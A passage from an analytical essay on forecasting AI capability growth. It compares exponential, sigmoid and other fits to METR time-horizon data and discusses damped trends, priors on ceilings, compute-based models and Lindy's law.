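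Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are 29% and 55% longer on version 1.1 than on the original suite, so the plateau needs to be scaled up for comparison. Using those same percentages, it would be between 4.5 and 5.5 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than twice that, and the lower limit of its interval, 5.3 hours, is near the top of that range. By November, the frontier had reached about a working week with GPT-6 Astra, at least seven times the adjusted plateau, although this was measured on a different suite.

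The forecast of a plateau at that level failed within months. METR's original exponential also underestimated the horizon, putting it at only about three hours in February 2026. Its seven-month doubling time was too long, and the faster growth rate since 2023 predicted the horizon better.

Ge and colleagues did not claim to know where the ceiling was. They wrote that data alone cannot in general rule out either curve, described continued exponential growth as plausible, and acknowledged that the comparison of errors was unfair because the curves minimised different things. The later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still describe their goal as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, a more modest claim that the failure of the predicted plateau does not refute.

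### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' main argument for a slowdown was a different model, which splits ability into two parts. One is the base model. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in text before answering, which developers began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The parts multiply:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)).

The term r applies only to models that use reasoning. When b and r are both sigmoids, the estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which is exactly a year later than the turning point from the simple sigmoid. The overall forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

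Newer readings can test this model. A logistic term can at most double after its turning point. Both terms would be past that point by July 2026, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold from then on. METR's original line reaches about five hours on that date, which puts the ceiling below 20 hours. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or 40 hours.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines in place of the sigmoids. The mean squared errors were 204 for sigmoids, 512 for splines and 2,875 for exponentials, and they took this as a sign that sigmoids were more plausible. But METR's plain exponential, which is the two-part exponential with γ₂ set to zero, had an error of 340. The more general model could have a larger error because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the success or failure of task attempts rather than to the horizons, so the errors in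 minutes don't measure how closely each model could follow the horizons.

Their explanation of the record is better than those scores suggest. Reasoning may well have restarted growth as gains from larger base models were fading. The data before 2026 could not show how much more growth reasoning could produce, or whether something else would follow it.

### Four trends that agree about the past

An independent Bayesian reanalysis in February 2026 compared trend shapes more evenly. It used METR's version 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend together. METR treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis allowed their difficulty to vary. It estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

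On this ability scale, a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The four candidates were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. Two scores compared them:

- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. It was 0.067 for all four.
- The leave-one-out score measures how much probability the model gave to each result when predicting it from the others. The four differed by at most about 6 points.

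In the forecasts, the saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the straight line, the quadratic and the power law always did eventually. Giving equal weight to the quadratic and the power law, the reanalysis put an 80% horizon of 125 working years at around April 2031. The straight line gave a date about 1.7 years later. If the 80% referred to tasks of average difficulty for their length, the equal-weight forecast moved to June 2030.

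A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the other shapes would probably not fit the early trend well. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a power law slightly faster than a straight line would fit the whole range best. The objection is sensible because a longer record makes a bend easier to detect. But when the reanalysis added the early models, the leave-one-out scores differed by only about 3 points, and the Brier score was 0.064. The early models also introduced a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well.

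Neither score is a demanding test of the trend, because the reanalysis let each AI model's ability lie above or below the trend line. GPT-5's results on the other tasks are the best evidence of whether it will solve a given task, so the shape of the trend hardly matters to the prediction. A stricter comparison would withhold every result from the newest models and then predict those results.

### Epoch AI's forecasting test

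Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted each curve to the early part of a record, predicted everything after it, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a compromise between predicting far enough ahead to be useful and having enough data to check the predictions.

Epoch AI applied this to four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On all but WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Overall, a pair of lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

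WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent training has not targeted this setting. Its data also cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI cautions that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up.

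None of the eight candidate curves levels off. They were a straight line, the reasoning split, a line with one possible break, a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The straight line grows the slowest, and it represents ordinary exponential growth because METR's horizons were already in logarithms. Epoch AI restricted the quadratic and the other smooth curves so that they could only bend upwards. The reasoning split and the line with one possible break use separate lines, so their second slope could have been lower than the first.

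The test therefore compared steady growth with faster growth but did not include a saturating curve. Including one would probably not have changed which curve forecast best, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling gives almost the same six-month forecast as an exponential. But it would have shown how near a ceiling could be without making the forecasts noticeably worse. As with the loss records, acceleration alone does not show how far away a limit is.

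Later evidence also points to acceleration. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

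### When the test runs out

METR's explanation for not fitting a logistic curve is partly right. METR says that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings, which is the flat valley described earlier. But it also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, even though a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit as well as the exponential does.

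A levelling curve may also reflect the limits of the test. Ordinary benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so they flatten even when ability keeps rising steadily. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering correctly rise by 1 each year, starting from −2. Its scores in successive years are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A sigmoid fits these scores perfectly, but its ceiling comes from the test's maximum score. Epoch AI avoids this problem by estimating ability from benchmarks of different difficulty, so that harder questions can still measure progress when easier ones no longer can.

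As a model solves more of the long tasks, the interval around its estimated time horizon widens, but the estimate does not flatten. Fewer failures remain for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate drops to one half, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the longest tasks. The interval widens mainly upwards, which explains Opus 4.6's upper limit of 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

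When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Adding longer tasks can reduce this uncertainty. Version 1.1 of the suite raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and Opus 4.5's upper limit fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are difficult to time, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31. Assumptions about long tasks also affect the results. METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

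GPT-6 Astra nearly solved an entire suite of tasks that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could therefore place the model's 50% time horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. An earlier forecast, using data up to April 2026, had a median of just over 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of the new range exceeds the median forecast for 2028.

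Adding harder tasks can help show whether a ceiling comes from the test or from the models' ability. If the test only lacked hard enough tasks, newer models will get longer horizons once they are added. If ability has levelled off, successive models will keep failing tasks that people can do, and the added tasks will narrow the interval around the same horizon. Faulty tasks can also look like a ceiling in ability, since no model can pass a task with a broken scorer. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 for version 1.1, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors.

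Measuring tasks by how long they take humans can also create a bend. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any rising shape. The fitted relation was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the flat stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years required little extra ability. If a similar flat or steep stretch exists among tasks lasting weeks, the trend will bend there even if ability grows steadily.

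A steady trend on these tasks also doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Faisal reports calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For tasks from the companies' own work, the 80% horizons were about 9 and 16 minutes, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June, which would mean that progress is much slower on everyday work than on METR's tasks. Real work has less clear-cut measures of success, so some of the gap may come from scoring.

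### How S-curves can add up to a steady trend

Ge and colleagues suggest that exponential growth may consist of several technologies, each of which levels off. They prove a theorem about a product of k sigmoids whose turning points are evenly spaced, at a distance α:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα).

Before the first turning point, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), because all k sigmoids are still growing exponentially. One sigmoid then levels off around each turning point. With three sigmoids and α = 4, the growth rate is close to 3 at first, about 2 between the first and second turning points, about 1 between the second and third, and close to zero soon after the last. On a logarithmic plot, the theorem therefore produces a line that keeps getting flatter, rather than a steady trend followed by a sudden plateau.

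It also assumes that technologies not yet invented already contribute to growth. The two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more realistic here, because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂·r, stays at 1 until reasoning is introduced and then rises to a limit. A series of such factors can produce a straight line as long as new ones keep being added.

Suppose each new technology eventually multiplies the time horizon by eight, and a new one arrives every 21 months. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the average doubling time is seven months. If each technology's gain also takes about 21 months to go from 10% to 90% complete on a log scale, the doubling time varies only between about 6 and 8.5 months. METR's measurements are far too noisy to show this variation. Successive generations of aircraft engines raised the air speed record in a similar way, until nobody funded the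 next generation.

If the sequence of technologies ended, the record would give almost no warning. In this example, halfway through the last technology's gain, growth is only about 4% slower than it would be if a successor were coming. From that point, the horizon would grow by less than a factor of three, whereas the straight line predicts unlimited growth.

Ge and colleagues and Epoch AI agree on much of the history, since both link the faster growth to reasoning models. Epoch AI extended the reasoning trend as a straight line. Ge and colleagues gave it a ceiling and said that continued growth would require another breakthrough. They left it to people who know the field to estimate the chance of a breakthrough, because release dates and horizons contain no information about future inventions.

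## Forecasting when the ceiling is unknown

A forecaster may still have to make a forecast when the data cannot determine the ceiling μ. How much the unknown ceiling matters depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast goes.

### How far to extend the simpler law

Leaving μ out of the fit causes bias, because a power law fitted to a bending curve overshoots. Estimating μ removes the bias but adds variance, because noise then moves the forecast more. While s is small, a longer horizon increases both errors by the same factor, so the better choice depends on s and not on the horizon. The power law has the smaller mean squared error, in logarithms, if the true s is below the standard error of the estimated s. With 30 points, 10% noise and a tenfold range, that standard error is 0.26, so the power law forecasts better if the ceiling is more than about five times the present level.

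This rule picks the better law, but both may be too inaccurate to use. The table gives the power law's errors for the same data, with k = 1.

| Forecast for | Typical error from noise | Overshoot, s = 0.1 | Overshoot, s = 0.25 | Overshoot, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5T | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| 2T | 5% | 8% | 18% | 28% |
| 3T | 6% | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 5T | 8% | 31% | 64% | 96% |
| 10T | 10% | 71% | 141% | 203% |

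An analyst who can accept an error of about 30% could forecast to 5T if s is 0.1, but only to 2T if s is 0.5. Analysts usually can't distinguish these cases from the data, so 2T is the sensible limit. A longer record barely changes this limit, because at the value of s that gives an even chance of detecting saturation, the power law overshoots by just under 40% at 2T whether the record spans a factor of 10 or 1,000.

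For exponential growth, the same figures apply to growth factors instead of multiples of T, so 2T becomes one more doubling. If a quantity doubles every seven months, the limit is seven months ahead.

### Damping the trend

Business forecasters often shrink the trend as the forecast moves further ahead. The standard method starts from Holt's exponential smoothing, which continually updates estimates of a series' level and its trend per period. Holt's forecast adds the full trend for every period ahead. The damped version multiplies the trend by a number φ, usually between 0 and 1, at each step. With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and φ = 0.9, the damped forecast adds 9, then 8.1, then 7.3. It reaches 159 after ten periods, compared with 200 for Holt's forecast, and never passes 190.

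Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared the two on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from the first of the M competitions, which are large public tests of forecasting methods. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors.

| Periods ahead | Linear trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
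| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |
| All horizons | 18.1% | 16.2% |

The median errors were much closer, 8.8% and 8.4%, so most of the gain came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts. Percentage error also penalises high forecasts more heavily, since a forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. Starting values affected accuracy more than damping did. The competition's own version of the linear method, which used worse starting values, had an error of 48.3% at 18 periods.

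Damping helped least on series with strong trends. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, and the two methods were about equally accurate on them. A rival system that damped every series had good median errors but made some extremely large errors. Gardner and McKenzie considered it too conservative, because its forecasts fell well below the data when a trend was real.

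The Theta method won the third competition with an average error of 13.0% across 3,003 series, compared with 13.6% for the damped trend. These errors are on a percentage measure that treats a forecast of double the actual value the same as a forecast of half. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, explains that Theta amounts to smoothing the level and adding half the slope of a straight line through the data. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, found that the procedure for fitting the damped trend chose some damping in 84% of the series, or 70% with different starting values.

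Theta's forecast therefore grows forever, but more slowly. So the competitions support shrinking the trend but give no particular support to a ceiling. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put damping first among their principles and built a simple benchmark that also halves the average growth.

The evidence also covers only short horizons. The fourth competition required six-year forecasts from at least 13 years of data, or 18-month forecasts from at least 42 months. No forecast extended beyond the end of its record by more than half the record's length, or past 1.5T, where the power law's error is only 17% even when s = 0.5.

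Forecasters disagree about how to extend a trend over longer horizons. In a checklist, Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend damping the trend towards zero when the forecast period is longer than the history. Gardner finds this too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Mergers or rule changes often leave him with a short relevant history but good reasons to expect growth throughout the forecast period.

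Gardner also cites Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989), which reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies and products and concluded that business forecasters mostly predicted too much growth. Forecasts for oil and solar power made the opposite error by predicting a ceiling too early, so forecasters don't seem to always err in one direction.

A damped trend implies a ceiling set by φ, which is chosen for how well the method predicts one step ahead. If a forecaster damps the trend in the logarithm of a quantity that doubles every period, the forecast levels off at 2^(φ/(1−φ)) times the present level. That is 16 times for φ = 0.8, 512 times for φ = 0.9 and about 524,000 times for φ = 0.95. These multiples are not estimates of a/μ. Gardner gives a more useful interpretation, in which a series is a chain of straight trends and φ/(1−φ) is the average number of periods before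 the trend changes, or nine periods at φ = 0.9.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

Data that cannot locate the ceiling may still put a lower bound on it. For example, a record might have 30 points over a tenfold range of t, with 10% noise and a last level of 100. If the points follow a power law with k = 1 as closely as the noise allows, the profile likelihood, with the one-sided 5% threshold of 2.71, excludes ceilings below about 270 at 95% confidence, though there may be no ceiling at all.

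The bound also gives a range for the forecast. The best-fitting curve with a ceiling of 270 reaches about 144 at 2T and 240 at 10T, while the power law reaches 200 and 1,000. The range at 2T is narrow enough to plan with, but at 10T it is so wide that it mainly shows there is more growth to come.

The figure of 270 holds only if the saturating formula is right. Sandberg and colleagues built curves with a late, sharp slowdown, and the earlier growth showed no sign of it. In such cases the ceiling could be much closer than a smooth formula allows. Without a formula, the only certain lower bound on the ceiling is the level already reached.

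Sandberg and colleagues suggest a rougher rule for logistic fits, which is to treat a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound. Early estimates drift towards twice the current level, and the true ceiling has often turned out far higher. If the slowdown is likely to set in strongly while the quantity is still small, they treat the estimate as an upper bound instead. Which case applies can't be determined from the data, so the rule requires some knowledge of the process. They also pass on Theodore Modis's suggestion to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points heavily.

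### Averages and priors

Averaging the forecasts of several methods has a good record. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12of its 17 most accurate methods were combinations. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) repeated the official test on 1,000 of the monthly series, and included an average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA (a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and errors). This average scored 13% better than a naive forecast that repeats the last seasonally adjusted value, while Theta alone scored 7% better than the naive forecast.

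Those gains come from errors that partly cancel over 18 months, but over long horizons the candidates' forecasts are too far apart for this to happen. Suppose adding μ does not improve the fit, so the penalty for the extra parameter makes the saturating law's AIC 2 points higher. The usual formula for turning AIC scores into weights then gives the power law 73% and the saturating law 27%, whatever the data. If the ceiling is three times the present level and growth so far is proportional to t, the power law predicts 1,000 times the present level at 1,000T, and the saturating law predicts 3 times. The weighted average of these forecasts is 732 times the present level, but averaging their logarithms gives 210 times, so the forecast depends heavily on the averaging method.

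Castle and colleagues recommend averaging only over "non-poisonous" methods. A formula that grows without limit poisons an arithmetic average once the horizon is long enough, because its forecast outweighs all the others.

Putting a prior on the ceiling makes the uncertainty more explicit. Sandberg and colleagues say that someone who knows nothing about the ceiling might assign it a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the ceiling exceeds c times the present level is 1/c. The median ceiling is then twice the present level, but the mean is infinite, so even with the prior fixed, a forecaster has to state whether the forecast is a median or a mean.

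Suppose the data exclude ceilings below three times the present level and fit every higher one equally well, and the analyst is willing to rule out anything above 1,000 times. With k = 1, three reasonable priors give these median forecasts, as multiples of the present level:

| Prior between 3 and 1,000 | Median ceiling | At 2T | At 10T | At 1,000T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6 |
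| Equal weight for every doubling | 55 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 52 |
| Equal weight for every value | 501 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 334 |

The choice of prior hardly affects the forecast at 2T, but at 1,000T the highest forecast is 56 times the lowest, entirely because of the analyst's assumptions. This is not a reason to avoid priors, because fitting a pure power law is equivalent to using a prior that puts all its weight on μ = 0.

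### Ceilings from outside the curve

Knowledge of the process can help estimate a ceiling that the curve does not yet show. Sandberg and colleagues use the example of an epidemic, which cannot infect more people than the population P. In the simplest models, infections begin to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is between 2 and 4, that share is between 50% and 75%. The final total is higher because infections continue during the decline. Even a poor estimate of R₀ narrows the range far more than early case counts could, although R₀ can change if people change their behaviour.

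By one rule of thumb, forecasts become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling. The rule doesn't help when the ceiling comes from the same fit as the forecast, because a fitted ceiling that is much too low makes the curve look further along than it is.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible ceilings for AI: on intelligence itself, on what the available resources can support, on silicon chips, on neural networks, and on the information in the training data. Any of them could stop growth, but Ord doesn't give a level for any. Some are so remote that they hardly constrain a forecast for the next decade. Ord also distinguishes limits on the level from limits on the growth rate. If each round of improvement needs some minimum time, accelerating growth settles into a steady exponential. A forecaster could mistake this change for the approach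 to a ceiling.

Some measures can grow without limit even when the ability they measure has a ceiling. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure that goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100%. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but other abilities could still be lacking.

Inputs are easier to forecast than ceilings. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie the growth of the time horizon to the growth of computing power. Their model has two equations:

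Y = F(A·C), and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use training compute. In the second equation, more experimental compute improves the algorithms faster, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. When training and experimental compute grow together and F is a power law, the growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

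They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 on the plain trend to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date is seven years later than on the plain trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow period.

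Several assumptions carry this result:

- Compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This excludes by assumption a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development through software alone. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but they did not let AI do the research.
- The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.
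- F stays a power law beyond the data.
- OpenAI's projection to 2030 is right, and compute afterwards keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030.

The third assumption raises the same problem again, with compute in place of time. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models, each with models of different sizes built by the same methods. A single straight line on log-log axes, shifted for each family and benchmark, explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how the models divided compute between size and data. The points flattened somewhat at the top. A curve that can bend explained 97% and put the one-week horizon seven years late instead of two. The fitted curve also has a ceiling, since its exponent is negative, but 30 data points from two families are a weak basis for estimating one.

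The second assumption has already failed. By November 2026 the 50% horizon had reportedly reached a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend in the model. At that pace it would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. The model can accommodate this only if compute growth also nearly doubled or if each increase in compute began to have a larger effect. The model's dates are therefore too old to rely on. The projected slowdown in compute is still too far off to have tested the proportionality. The reasoning about delays still holds, since slower compute growth would delay the most distant milestones the most.

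### The age of the trend

In the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that also collected failed sigmoids, Scott Alexander suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who know nothing about the process. The law holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of a visitor to a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous interval. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

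If we assume that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted A years has a probability of A/(A + r) of lasting at least r more. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives A = 7, so the chance that it lasts at least two more years is about 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is about 22%. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 50%.

Astral Codex Ten calls the starting date somewhat arbitrary, and the answer depends on it heavily.

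| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, which the essay dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| "Scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The last row is hard to dismiss because Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's measurements show growth speeding up with the reasoning models. By that definition, the seven-year trend already ended when growth accelerated. The rule predicts when the next change will come but not its direction, so the 22% covers a slower exponential or a further acceleration as well as a plateau.

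The assumed distribution matters about as much. The calculation uses a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, which is so heavy-tailed that the mean remaining time is infinite, and seven years is only the median. For the mean to be seven years, as "on average" would normally imply, the exponent has to be 2. The chance of ending within two years then rises to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining time drops to 2.9 years. Alexander is unsure what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

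The assumption that forecasters arrive at a random point in a trend's life is also doubtful. Once a trend has become conspicuous, people start asking whether it will end, and far more are asking about AI now than in 2019. If a typical forecast comes late in a trend's life, the rule overstates how much time is left.

Assuming ignorance about time also gives a very different forecast from assuming ignorance about level. Seven more years of doubling every seven months would be 12 doublings, or growth by a factor of 4,096. Applying the Pareto prior to the level instead puts the median ceiling at twice the present level, which the exponential would reach in seven months. Sandberg and colleagues warn against carrying the argument from time to level, because a sigmoid is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time and is least likely to be found halfway up. They cautiously accept the age rule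 for estimating the date of the turning point if the starting date is known, and cite the physicist Carlton Caves's critiques of the rule.

The 22% figure rests on a single trend and an arbitrary starting point, so it is better read as "not negligible, but not likely" than as a measurement. It is still a more useful default than a fitted turning point that always lands near the present.

### Who has to prove what

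Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either model the process, with figures for data centres and algorithms, or explain why the trend's age is not the right default for estimating how much longer it will last. This demand is fair within limits. "Every exponential bends" was equally true ten doublings ago, so it can't be used to predict when the bend will come.

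The same demand applies to people who extend the line. A good power-law or exponential fit does not rule out a bend, as the threefold overshoot at s = 0.5 illustrates. Ord similarly argues that no finite record can show whether growth will become explosive, because that depends on what happens after the record ends. Anyone who forecasts the year in which AI will complete a year's work is assuming something about μ, whether or not they state it.

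The further a forecast extends beyond the observed data, the more justification it needs. Existing measurements are nearly enough to forecast one doubling ahead, but forecasting ten more doublings, or a plateau after two, also requires an argument about the process that produced the data.

### Which observations would help most

Following the growth for longer helps most, and even one later observation makes a large difference. The table shows the effect of adding one equally noisy later observation to the usual 30 points, which have 10% noise and cover a tenfold range. These results apply while s is small.

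| Extra observation | Standard error of s | Points within the old range that would help as much |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.26 | |
| at 1.5T | 0.16 | about 50 |
| at 2T | 0.11 | about 140 |
| at 3T | 0.06 | about 470 |

Forecasters often cannot wait for the curve to level off, and the best substitute is to measure whatever limits growth. In AI, this would include comparing training runs that differ only in compute and extend past the present range, testing the best models on tasks long enough to make them fail, and tracking the actual growth of compute. A marked slowdown in compute growth would be especially informative, because it would show whether the horizon's growth also slows, as Whitfill and colleagues predict. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report how long each round of improvement takes, which would give warning of a limit on the growth rate.

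### What a forecast should disclose

A reader can judge a long-range forecast only if the forecaster states the range of the data, the formula, the assumed errors, the interval for the ceiling (and whether it lacks an upper limit), and the longest horizon at which anyone has tested the method. A forecaster who uses a prior should also give the result under at least one other prior. A forecaster who uses the age of a trend should state when the trend began and what would count as its end.

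For the record that now stands at 100, a disclosure might read: "We have thirty independent observations over a tenfold range, with errors of about 10%. If growth follows a saturating power law, the ceiling is at least 270, but the data do not put an upper limit on it. At twice the present t, we expect a value between 144 and 200, before allowing for noise. At ten times the present t, the value could be anywhere from 240 to 1,000, and any single number in that range reflects our assumptions about the ceiling."
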